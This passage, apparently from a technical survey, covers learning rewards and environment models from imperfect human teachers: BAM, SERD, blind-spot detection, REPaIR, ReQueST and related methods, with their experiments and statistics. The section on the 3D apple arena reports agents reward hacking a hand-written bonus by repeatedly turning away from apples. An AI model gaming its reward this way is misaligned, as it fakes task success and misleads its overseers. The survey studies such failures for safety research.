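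With demonstrations alone, BAM did at least as well as the better of cloning and model-based IRL in every environment. It clearly beat both in farming, beat cloning in the gravity game and beat model-based IRL in Doorway. When the agent also practised on its own and received approval signals, model-based IRL caught up in most environments, because the agent could now observe what happened away from the teacher's routes. BAM kept an advantage in the grids with obstacles, where the other way to learn about the obstacles was to bump into each one.

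Approval signals without demonstrations proved very inefficient for all three algorithms, probably because a signal applies only to an action the agent happened to try, while a demonstration shows a whole route to the goal. Loftin and colleagues did not evaluate BAM on signals alone, so the evidence that it can learn transitions from a teacher comes mainly from demonstrations, with feedback as a supplement.

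The prior knowledge built into the models also helped. In the farming tasks, the transition model only had to learn which of three implements worked on which of three types of ground. In the gravity game, it only had to match colours to directions. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that they could use such compact models because they already knew what kinds of rules the environments could have. An agent in a real hospital would have to consider many more possibilities.

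### Results with people

To test the algorithms with human teachers, the researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. Of the 129 who started, 58 finished, taking 33 minutes on average. Each taught three agents in each of two environments, one agent per algorithm in random order. They could switch freely between demonstrating and giving feedback. The table shows how many sessions produced policies that earned at least 80% of the best possible return.

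| Environment | Sessions per algorithm | BAM | Model-based IRL | Cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Rooms | 27 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Doorway | 27 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Two Fields | 31 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Three Fields | 31 | 20 | 12 | 2 |

Across all four environments, BAM reached the threshold in 57 of 116 sessions, model-based IRL in 34 and cloning in 7. The difference between BAM and model-based IRL is significant in the pooled data (p = 0.0001), but the test treats sessions as independent even though each person contributed several. At a lower threshold of 50% of the best return, these two algorithms succeeded about equally often.

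The results for single environments are less secure. The difference between 14 successes and 6 in Two Rooms has a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But the researchers made more than forty such comparisons, so a couple would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the algorithms were equally good. They therefore applied a fairly lenient correction, which allows an expected 20% of the reported differences to be false. The difference between 14 and 6 was no longer significant after this correction, but the one between 14 and 1 was, as was BAM's advantage over model-based IRL in the number of episodes needed to reach 80% in both farming environments.

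Doorway was the clearest illustration of BAM in simulation but its weakest case with people, where BAM had 5 successes and the two alternatives had 4 each. The successful BAM sessions were quicker, averaging about 15 episodes against 27 or 28, but each average comes from only four or five sessions.

### Blocked or merely costly

A detour can have more than one explanation. Suppose the robot's grid has a polished floor in place of the three wall squares, and the teacher would rather keep it clean. If she subtracts 0.33 for each crossing, then "right" is worth 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48, the same as with the wall. She still goes up first with probability 0.63, so no algorithm could use this choice alone to distinguish a wall from a polished floor.

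The difference matters when the task changes. If the next goal is worth 5 instead of 1, crossing the polished floor is worth 5 × 0.81 − 0.33, or about 3.7, and going around is worth about 2.7, so the teacher would drive straight across. If there is a wall, she will go around however much the goal is worth. A robot that mistook the wall for a penalty would drive into it once the goal was worth enough. If it mistook the polish for a wall, it would take the longer route even in an emergency.

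A second task can therefore separate the two explanations, as long as the cost of crossing stays the same. BAM relies on a related principle: each task has its own costs, but all tasks share one transition model. It can therefore explain an obstacle that affects four tasks with either one wall or four separate sets of costs. The wall is simpler and needs less data. This works less well for something the teacher avoids in every task, such as a flower bed, because BAM may conclude that the robot cannot drive there.

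Loftin and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement, in which model-based IRL learned an extra set of costs shared by all tasks. This helped little in most environments and made the results worse in the gravity game. A shared cost can make a square unattractive, but it cannot represent where an untried action would lead. However, the comparison was not entirely even, because in farming and gravity the shared costs had far more parameters than the transition models.

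The confusion can also make the environment look too favourable. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses fitting rewards and transitions together without prior assumptions. Each update raises the reward for what the expert did and changes the transition model so that her actions lead to more valuable states. The algorithm then cannot distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic transitions. A policy trained on those transitions is open to model exploitation.

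Varying the tasks helps to identify the transitions, and demonstrations under different transitions help to identify the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier proofs that a reward function can carry over to new environments if experts demonstrate the task under sufficiently different transitions. Because demonstrations are expensive, its method chooses the environments in which another demonstration would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. If the robot's teacher went around the squares on one floor but straight across them on another where they were certainly passable, she would be very unlikely to have a fixed dislike of them.

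### When the teacher is wrong

BAM assumes that the teacher's beliefs about transitions are true. Its simulated teachers met this assumption because they followed the optimal policy for the real environment. The human participants moved the agent around small grids themselves, so they could easily find out what was possible. Neither experiment tested what happens when a teacher is mistaken about transitions.

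Suppose the wall has a door in front of the robot that the teacher believes is locked, though it is open. She takes the long way round, so BAM fits a solid wall there. One recorded trip through the door would rule out a solid wall, but BAM might then fit a door that opens one time in ten. That door would allow for the recorded trip and give her first move, up, a probability of 0.55, not much below the 0.63 for a solid wall. It would match neither the real door nor her belief, because BAM uses a single transition model for both. The agents in these experiments also chose the action that looked best under their current estimates, so a robot that expected the door to be locked would be unlikely to try it.

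Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, make the opposite assumption, that poor play is sensible behaviour by someone with mistaken beliefs about how the controls work, and they estimate those beliefs. Recorded transitions show what happened, not what the person expected to happen, so the algorithm can't estimate the beliefs from them directly. Instead, it searches for transition probabilities under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal.

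To infer what a person expects her actions to do, Reddy and colleagues take the rewards of the training tasks as known, and they either know the real transitions or learn them separately. Even then, a single task is not enough. If she always tries to reach the same target, any action is consistent with her expecting it to take her straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. The researchers can also restrict her expected outcomes to those that some real action could produce.

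The researchers tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The fitted beliefs described a game that ran more slowly than the real one. The researchers then used these beliefs to assist the players. When a player pressed a key, a program inferred where she seemed to expect the craft to go, then took the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. The players landed significantly more often and crashed less often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

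The improvement shows that the fitted beliefs were useful, but the players may not have held them. Slow reactions, for instance, might produce similar play. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real physics and still plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard.

The two assumptions suit different teachers. A nurse who has worked in a building for years probably has a more accurate understanding of its doors than a new robot's model provides, while a beginner at Lunar Lander has a less accurate understanding of the spacecraft than the game's own code provides. A teacher who is right about most things and wrong about a few is harder to handle, because BAM cannot distinguish the correct beliefs from the mistaken ones.

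### Estimating everything together

Three years before BAM, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) formulated the problem of estimating the reward, the teacher's beliefs and the real transitions separately. In its method, SERD, the teacher's actions depend on the reward and her beliefs, while the recorded transitions depend on the real environment. The experiments, however, assumed that her beliefs were correct, which leaves the same two unknowns as in BAM.

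| Method | Reward | Teacher's beliefs | Real transitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAM | Estimated for each task | Assumed correct | Estimated |
| SERD, as formulated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |
| SERD, as tested | Estimated | Assumed correct | Estimated |
| Reddy and colleagues | Known in training tasks | Estimated | Known or learned separately |

The SERD experiments used a grid based on a satellite image. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in forest, so an expert had to weigh a shortcut through the trees against a longer but more reliable path. The expert's choices therefore carried information about how hard it was to move through forest, even in places she rarely went. SERD used this information to estimate 45 transition parameters together with the reward. With few demonstrations, its transition model was more accurate than one based on recorded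 transitions alone, and its policies did better when transferred to a second satellite image.

Results are worse when the person's beliefs can't be assumed correct. Reddy and colleagues tested a variant of SERD that estimated the reward and the person's beliefs together, in a setting where those beliefs were wrong. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which first learned the beliefs on tasks with known rewards. They connect this result to Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theoretical analysis of how hard it is to infer from behaviour alone both what people want and how rationally they pursue it.

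More recent work allows for the many transition models that could explain the same behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) assume the reward is known and require every action the expert took to be better, by at least a fixed margin, than every action she did not take in the same state. Infinitely many transition models usually satisfy this condition, so one version of the method samples many of them. The spread of the sample helped predict which new tasks the learned models would handle badly.

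Their comparison with SERD's approach includes intensive care data. Clinicians had never given a particular intravenous treatment to patients in one type of state, so there was no record of what would follow. The SERD-style method assigned all the probability to a single next state, which Benac and colleagues consider unrealistic because the body is so complex. Their own method spread the probability over many states, which is close to treating the outcome as unknown.

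Benac and colleagues also measured how much the expert's choices improved the transition model. In a grid of 25 states, the version of their method that returns a single model led to a near-optimal action in 65% of states, compared with 37% for a model based on counts of recorded transitions. Yet the total error in the transition probabilities fell only from 141 to 137. When they changed the reward so that the best actions were ones the expert had not shown, the advantage shrank to 51% against 39% in the grid and 50% against 46% in a set of randomly generated environments. The expert's choices gave much more information about which actions suited her purpose than about where the other actions would lead.

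## Blind-spot detection: noisy reports of where a simulator is wrong

A simulator can be wrong because it leaves something out. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar et al., 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A policy trained there treats an ambulance like any other large white vehicle and keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the agent has no input that distinguishes the two. An ensemble may not help either, since all its members receive the same incomplete input.

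BAM filled gaps in a transition model by interpreting a teacher's choices. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the simulator and the policy as they are, and use raters' reports to predict where the policy will go wrong. They call these places *blind spots*. If *o* is what the agent perceives, and π(o) is the action its policy then takes, the definition is

o is a blind spot if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that the agent perceives as o

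Here A is the rater's verdict on an action, 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable.

### Correct labels that conflict

Suppose a car meets ten large white vehicles, nine vans and one ambulance, and keeps its speed each time. The rater can see the difference and marks the action acceptable for the vans and unacceptable for the ambulance. All ten labels are correct, but the car records them under a single observation, so they seem to contradict each other.

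A majority vote labels this observation safe, as MIT News noted in a report on the research that used the same proportions. Collecting more labels does not help, because a thousand encounters would still give about 900 acceptable labels and 100 unacceptable ones. The vote misses the blind spot because an observation counts as one if anything bad ever happens there, even if the outcome is usually acceptable.

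Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this conflict *state representation noise*. A single unacceptable label proves that an observation is a blind spot, while acceptable labels, however many there are, only make that less likely. Suppose that one observation in five is a blind spot and that a blind spot produces an unacceptable label 10% of the time. After ten acceptable labels in a row, the probability of a blind spot is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8), or 8%. After thirty, it is about 1%.

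Retraining the policy on the labels would not solve the problem, because the van and the ambulance look the same to the agent but require different actions. But the agent can learn to ask a human when it perceives a large white vehicle.

### Collecting the labels

With *corrections*, the agent acts and a rater steps in whenever the agent is about to do something unacceptable. If the rater doesn't step in, the action is labeled acceptable. This method labels the agent's own actions, but someone has to watch it constantly.

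With *demonstrations*, the rater acts and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. This is usually easier for the rater, but a difference does not prove a mistake. If the rater brakes gently behind a motorcycle and the agent would have kept its speed, both actions may be fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call these false alarms *action mismatch noise*. A rater can remove them by reviewing the mismatches afterwards.

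For comparison, the researchers also collected labels in randomly chosen states. This would be hard to do on a real road, but it shows how much worse the other methods do because they cover only the states that one driver visits.

### Estimating the hidden label

To combine conflicting labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the *Dawid-Skene* procedure, a statistical method from 1979 for estimating how often observers make errors. It starts by setting each observation's probability of being a blind spot to its share of unacceptable labels. Then it alternates between two steps:

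1. Treat the current probabilities as correct, and estimate what share of observations are blind spots and how often blind spots and safe observations each produce an unacceptable label.
2. Treat those rates as correct, and recalculate the probability that each observation is a blind spot.

The table shows one round on invented demonstration data, with ten labels for each observation.

| What the car perceives | Mismatches | Starting probability | After one round |
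| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Small car | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Motorcycle | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Large white vehicle | 4 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

In step 1, the share of blind spots is (0.10 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.125. The mismatch rate for blind spots is (0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 4) / (0.50 × 10) = 0.34. The same calculation for safe observations gives (0.90 × 1 + 0.60 × 4) / (3.50 × 10) = 0.094.

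In step 2, the large white vehicle has four mismatches and six matches. Their weight is 0.125 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66⁶ = 0.000138 if the vehicle is a blind spot and 0.875 × 0.094⁴ × 0.906⁶ = 0.000038 if it is safe. The probability of a blind spot is therefore 0.138 / (0.138 + 0.038) = 0.78, and a second round raises it to 0.98. A majority vote would have labelled all four observations safe.

The procedure succeeds here because the large white vehicle stands out from the rest. If it had produced only one mismatch, its record would have been identical to the motorcycle's, and both would have ended the first round at 0.06. With demonstrations, a rare danger can therefore still be mistaken for a harmless difference in driving style.

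With corrections or reviewed demonstrations, the researchers add a constraint that safe observations never produce unacceptable labels. A single unacceptable label is then enough to mark an observation as a blind spot, so the car would identify the ambulance problem from one report. But a rater who entered one unacceptable label by mistake would also mark a safe observation as a blind spot, regardless of its other labels.

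### Asking only where a blind spot is likely

To classify observations that nobody has labelled, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the features the agent perceives. This works only if the missing feature correlates with visible ones, as being an ambulance correlates with being large and white.

Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could be right most of the time by calling everything safe. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data until the two classes are equally common. This makes the classifier's blind-spot probabilities too high, so they hold back 30% of the data to choose a cutoff at which the share of flagged observations matches the share estimated by Dawid-Skene. The agent asks for the best action when the probability is above the cutoff and otherwise follows its own policy.

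### Catcher and FlappyBird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on modified versions of two simple games. In Catcher, the agent learns to move a paddle under falling fruit. In the version that stands in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right side of the screen is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high before swooping through. The real-world version has copper pipes, where the agent loses 100 points for flying high. The agent cannot perceive a fruit's type or a pipe's material.

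All the labels came from a program rather than people, using the value of every action in the "real" game. Its strict setting accepted only the best action, while its lenient setting rejected only serious mistakes.

The Catcher columns below give the F1 score on observations outside the labelled data. F1 combines the share of real blind spots that the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The FlappyBird columns show the results when the agent used the classifier to decide when to ask.

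| Source of labels | Catcher F1, strict | Catcher F1, lenient | FlappyBird reward, lenient | Requests for help, lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |

With the strict rater, labeling random states gave F1 scores of 0.99, even when the labels came from mismatches. Dawid-Skene handled the noise well, and most of the drop in scores in the table came from which states the labels covered.

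A good Catcher player stays away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain no labels for the states close to it, which the agent's own policy reaches. Reviewing the mismatches made this worse. Without a review, the agent treated every difference from the demonstrator as a possible danger, so it asked for help early and stayed away from bad fruit. After a review had correctly marked the distant states as safe, the agent approached the fruit without asking and reached unlabelled states. In FlappyBird with the lenient rater, the agent scored worse with reviewed labels than by never asking for help, which earned −316. Always asking earned 13, and even corrections closed only 58% of the gap between those two scores.

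Corrections leave a different gap. The rater steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous states, so an agent that starts a game in one of them has no labels to go by. The journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), fills this gap with a transition model fitted to the correction data. The researchers use the model to predict where the agent would have gone without the interruption, then copy the unacceptable label to the next few predicted states. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent run into danger to collect the labels. Wrong predictions can also mark safe states as dangerous, but the researchers accept some extra caution as the better error.

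### Better labels and a worse score

The journal version also tested a less skilled demonstrator, who chose at random among the acceptable actions. In Catcher, this raised the accuracy of Dawid-Skene from 48% to 93%. With the perfect demonstrator, only some of the safe observations had no mismatches. Dawid-Skene separated these from everything else and so mistook many safe observations for blind spots. The random choices produced mismatches everywhere, but far more in real blind spots, which made it easier to separate blind spots from safe observations.

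Yet the agent's average reward fell from 45 to −10. Dawid-Skene now underestimated how common blind spots were, so the calibration set the cutoff too high, and the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. With the perfect demonstrator, false alarms had protected the agent by making it ask more often. Setting the cutoff with a third of the labels, which came from perfect demonstrations, and fitting the classifier to the other two thirds worked much better than using the varied demonstrations alone.

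### Errors that depend on the situation

Dawid-Skene, as used here, assumes the same error rates for every observation of a given class. Like any method that relies on the labels alone, it also cannot detect errors that all raters share. If all the raters mistook an unmarked ambulance for a van, the car would treat the observation like an empty road. Raters who cannot see an action's outcome may share such errors.

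In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues accept that people have blind spots too. They model the weaknesses of both the human and the agent, and use the two models to decide which should be in control.

Ordinary noise can also look like a blind spot. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) used the actions of a simulated colour-blind agent to infer what it could not see. When 30% of the agent's behaviour was noise, the odd actions were attributed to additional blind spots under a model without a noise term. Adding the term made the estimates more accurate.

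A fixed error rate is easy to correct for. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats an automated judge of whether an agent has completed a task as a noisy yes-or-no signal, and reviews earlier methods that correct for fixed rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If it passes 55% of attempts, the true success rate is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 50%. But if the judge passes 80% of failures on one kind of task, a policy that always fails at that task would get a corrected success rate of 86%, and training would favour its behaviour.

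*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models errors that vary in this way by making the chance of a wrong preference depend on the features of the two clips. A rater may, for instance, confuse clips that look alike or miss a detail that is hard to see. Existing methods for cleaning preference data struggle to detect such errors. *COLLIE* (2026), a method for teaching agents varied skills within limits set by human labels, did better in an easier test. It still worked when labels were randomised in a band around the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where people would be least certain. The test was easier because these errors were random, unlike the error that results when all raters place the boundary too far out.

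### Complementary models and REPaIR

An agent that asks for help at every suspected blind spot takes up a person's time. Deng, Xiang and Kang (2021), in *Build complementary models on human feedback for simulation to the real world*, propose using noisy human feedback to fit a second model that corrects the simulator-trained policy. This could greatly reduce the number of requests, but the ambulance problem remains. If the second model has only the policy's inputs, it too must choose the same action for both vehicles. It can make that action more cautious, but it would need an additional input to tell the vehicles apart.

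REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) corrects the feedback instead. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, start from the idea that a source can be reliable in some states and wrong in others. A person who does not know how far a robot's arm can bend, for example, may give good advice except near its limits. REPaIR therefore estimates trust separately for each combination of state, action and signal, by checking the signal against the total reward at the end of the episode:

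trust in praise = (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

trust in criticism = 1 − (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

R is the highest return of any episode so far that contained the combination, and "lowest" and "highest" are the minimum and maximum of R over all combinations. The agent keeps a signal if its trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if its trust is below a lower threshold, and ignores it if its trust is between the two.

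In the simulated task, the agent had to put four objects into one bin and two into another. It lost 1 point for each move and earned 100 for finishing correctly, so a perfect run scored 94. Suppose the values of R range from −106 to 94, and the best episode containing a certain move scored 54. Praise for that move then has a trust of 160 / 200 = 0.8, and criticism has a trust of 0.2. With the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35 that the researchers used for one algorithm, the agent keeps the praise and ignores the criticism.

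The rule uses the best episode because a good action can easily occur in a run that fails for other reasons. But an episode can also score well despite a small mistake. If the agent puts an object in the wrong bin, takes it out again and finishes perfectly, the episode scores 92. Correct criticism of the misplacement then has a trust of only 0.01, so REPaIR turns it into praise.

Most importantly, REPaIR needs a correct reward function. A score for reaching the goal can be enough, without a reward for every step, but the agent must measure that score reliably and reach the goal often enough to learn from it. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that without a correct reward or other information, an agent with an imperfect teacher cannot tell what behaviour people want. REPaIR can therefore speed up learning when the goal is known, but it cannot check a reward model when human judgements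 are the only evidence about the goal.

The researchers added REPaIR to Policy Shaping, which uses feedback to change how likely the agent is to try each action, and to two methods that combine TAMER with ordinary reward. A program gave correct feedback in anywhere from none to all of the states. They compared REPaIR with the same algorithms set to ten fixed levels of trust in the feedback, since a designer would not know its quality beforehand. With correct feedback in 40% of states, REPaIR did significantly better than at least eight of the ten levels for every algorithm. With perfect feedback, it did significantly worse than five of the ten for one TAMER method and six for the other. They reported an advantage over ignoring the feedback only when at least 60% of states received correct feedback, or 80% for one of the TAMER methods.

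They also tried REPaIR on a robot arm learning to grasp a cup. A camera system gave the feedback, which was positive for movements towards the cup, but the arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. The reward came from the gripper, which could not close fully if it was holding the cup. Over five runs each, the total reward averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with Policy Shaping at high trust and 1,027 with Policy Shaping at low trust. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

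## ReQueST: ratings of imagined behaviour

A rater who keeps an agent out of danger also keeps dangerous states out of its training data, as happened with the bad fruit in Catcher. Collecting labels for such states with a real car would mean crashing it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), in which the agent imagines these states instead. ReQueST first fits a transition model, and a rater then labels imagined rollouts.

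### Building a query

In the first stage, which doesn't involve a rater, the agent collects transitions, mostly by acting at random in these experiments. It fits a transition model to them by maximum likelihood, along with a model of the initial states. Together, the two models assign a probability p(τ) to any rollout τ. Random exploration can be unsafe, but Reddy and colleagues point out that one transition model can be reused for many later tasks. Recordings of careful experts or of past accidents could also replace the random data.

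The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks that classify each transition as good, unsafe or neutral. Their averaged probabilities give the reward:

R̂ = P(good) × R_good + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe + P(neutral) × R_neutral

The designer sets the reward values for good, unsafe and neutral transitions. In a navigation task these were 1, −10 and 0, so a transition with a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe had a reward of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. In Car Racing, a video game seen from above, they were 10, −1 and 0, and the same probabilities would give 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. How much risk the agent accepts therefore depends on the designer's values as well as the rater's labels.

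ReQueST constructs four kinds of query, each by searching for a rollout that maximises a different quantity.

| What the query maximises | Purpose | Example from Car Racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | Get labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
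| Predicted badness | Add examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Spread the labels out while uncertainty estimates are still poor | The car stands still, since most labelled cars were moving |

Uncertainty means disagreement within the ensemble, measured by how far each network's probabilities are from the average (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). If two networks give a transition a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, with the rest on neutral, the score is 0.37. If all four give 50%, the average is the same but the score is 0, because the networks give identical probabilities, even though each rates unsafe and neutral as equally likely.

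After each round of labels, the agent refits the reward model and constructs new queries. The rater can stop once the rollouts with the highest and lowest predicted rewards look right and the uncertain ones are truly ambiguous. The agent then acts by *model-predictive control*, which Chua and colleagues also used. It simulates sequences of actions, carries out the beginning of the best one, and plans again from the state it has actually reached, which limits how far prediction errors can build up.

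### Realistic or informative

Without some restriction, a query could show something impossible. ReQueST therefore searches for the rollout that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four quantities in the table and λ is a *realism weight* that penalises improbable rollouts. Suppose a plausible skid has J = 2 and log p = −5, while a leap off the map has J = 6 and log p = −50. At λ = 0, the leap wins by 6 to 2. At λ = 0.1, the skid wins by 1.5 to 1. At the extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the search chooses the actions and the transition model determines every state that follows.

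In the navigation task, an agent moves around a unit square to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It starts in one corner in training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, in testing. Each query showed a single step from the training corner, and the agent could move at most 0.01 per step, so a realistic query (λ = ∞) could not show the trap. With λ = 0, a query could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. The researchers designed the task so that λ = 0 should succeed and λ = ∞ should fail, and they did.

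In Car Racing, an infinite realism weight (λ = ∞) worked best. Training and test episodes started in the same kinds of state, so there was less to gain from unrealistic queries, and raters may struggle to interpret them. A low realism weight is therefore useful when the agent will face states far from its data and the rater can still understand the queries.

### Tests with a simulated rater

A program labelled every query according to the true reward function. In navigation, ReQueST's reward model learned to detect every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. When the program labelled only real rollouts from the training environment, the reward model never learned about the trap and the agent failed 75% of the time.

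The queries that maximised predicted reward also revealed an error before the agent could act on it. The initial demonstrations led from neutral states to good ones inside the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward further in the same direction. The first reward-maximising queries therefore showed places beyond the goal, which the program labelled neutral.

These results are weak evidence about learned transition models, because the researchers wrote the navigation task's transition rule by hand. ReQueST's advantage in that task also depended on changing the agent's starting corner after training. When the agent started where it had trained, ReQueST did no better than labelling real rollouts, and sometimes did worse. In Car Racing, ReQueST did better even without such a change, mainly because the real rollouts seldom showed the car off the road.

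### Apples, cliffs and blocks

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people. The agent sees a small virtual arena in first person and has to eat three apples by moving up to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the first version of the task, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

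Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring while trying not to fall, and their 15,000 recordings were used to train a transition model that predicts camera images. The reward model took 10 hours of human work. In each of two rounds, one contractor drew reward curves, called *reward sketches*, for short imagined clips. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near an edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 were generated to maximise or minimise predicted reward. To act, the agent imagined 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and planned again.

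The ReQueST agents ate about two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. R2D2, a *model-free* algorithm (one that learns without a transition model), ate all three, but even in its best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while recording. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall and repeated the whole process, the agent's safety did not change significantly, because the contractors had also marked the approach to the edge as bad. Some dangers have no approach that could be marked. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

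In the second version, the arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them sets a conventional agent's reward. R2D2 pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and ate hardly any apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, although it had more unsafe events here than in the cliff arenas. The comparison was uneven, because the ReQueST agent took its reward from the model of the contractors' curves, in which they marked any approach to a block as bad, while R2D2 had no penalty for touching the blocks and got its only reward through them.

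Reward curves were essential. When the researchers used the original labels of good, unsafe and neutral instead, the agents barely managed to eat one apple. "Good" now meant eating an apple, which happened in only about 10 of the first 500 clips, while a curve gives information about every frame in which an apple is visible.

### What the bonus added

The curves based reward on the agent's distance from an apple, with the highest reward right in front of it, so on their own they would have taught the agent to walk up to an apple and stop. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written rule that pays a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which should happen when the agent eats an apple and it disappears. Standing beside an apple earns at most 1 per step, or about 63 over a 100-step plan after discounting, so a bonus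 early in the plan is worth more.

The rule also led to reward hacking. Some agents walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the predicted reward collapsed, then turned back and did it again. Although the researchers had tried to avoid writing a reward function by hand, they did write this small part of it, and the agents exploited it.

Rahtz and colleagues traced other failures by starting the transition model from the state in which an agent had gone wrong. They then steered the simulation by keyboard while watching the predicted reward. In one case, an agent turned its back on a visible apple. It had imagined going to the apple, but the reward model had predicted no reward for doing so. More often, apples flickered in and out of view in the imagined images, and the predicted reward fluctuated with them. Long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. They suspect that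 poor images caused most of the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model's error on held-out curves was also a poor guide to how well an agent would perform. The held-out clips did not necessarily show the states the agent would visit, and the bonus made small errors matter. In the end, the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be an option in the real world.

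### A correct label on a false picture

ReQueST's raters see only behaviour simulated by the transition model, so errors in that model can cause further errors in the reward model. Suppose the grid robot's transition model, fitted to drives across open floor, shows the robot passing through the wall. The rater's curve rises as the robot nears the goal, which is correct for the behaviour shown. If the reward model's inputs are the state and the action, it learns that driving at the wall is good. If its only input is the square the robot reaches, it correctly learns that squares near the goal are good, but the agent plans with the same faulty transition model and still drives at the wall.

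Every rater would see the same gap, so adding raters or using a reward ensemble would not reveal this shared error. The queries can make the problem worse, since a search for high predicted reward may favour rollouts in which the transition model's errors benefit the agent. Model exploitation can therefore occur before any policy has been deployed.

The contractors' instructions in the apple task show how this could happen in less obvious ways. Contractors were told to draw 0 if a clip was too blurred to follow, and to treat a half-transparent apple as absent. Both rules are sensible for unclear images, but the first gives a neutral label to a blurred view of the cliff edge, which would get the worst label if it were clear. Contractors were also told to draw 0 if an apple disappeared as the agent approached. When an apple disappears this way from the transition model's prediction, the predicted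 reward drops just as it does when the agent eats one, so the rollout could receive the bonus of 100.

The raters also had no way to report that the picture itself was wrong, which is the kind of judgement that RENEW uses.

### How the two errors add up

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much each error affects the result. The agent has only a fixed set of recordings, such as past treatments of intensive care patients, and cannot try anything new. The algorithm, Sim-OPRL, fits a transition model to the recordings once and never changes it. It then asks an expert which imagined rollouts they prefer.

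When choosing queries, the algorithm seeks out uncertainty about what the expert wants and avoids uncertainty about what will happen. For each member of an ensemble of reward models, it trains a policy to maximise that member's reward minus a penalty wherever the transition models' predictions differ. It then asks the expert about pairs of rollouts from different policies for which the reward models' predictions of the expert's answer differ most. It penalises the final policy for both kinds of uncertainty.

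Pace and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy's expected return falls short of the best possible return by at most

ε_T + ε_R

Up to logarithmic factors, the transition term ε_T shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded transitions, and the reward term ε_R in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of preferences. The transition term is also multiplied by a coverage factor, which measures how large a candidate transition model's error can be along the best policy's route relative to its error on the recordings. This factor is large if the recordings seldom show what the best policy would do.

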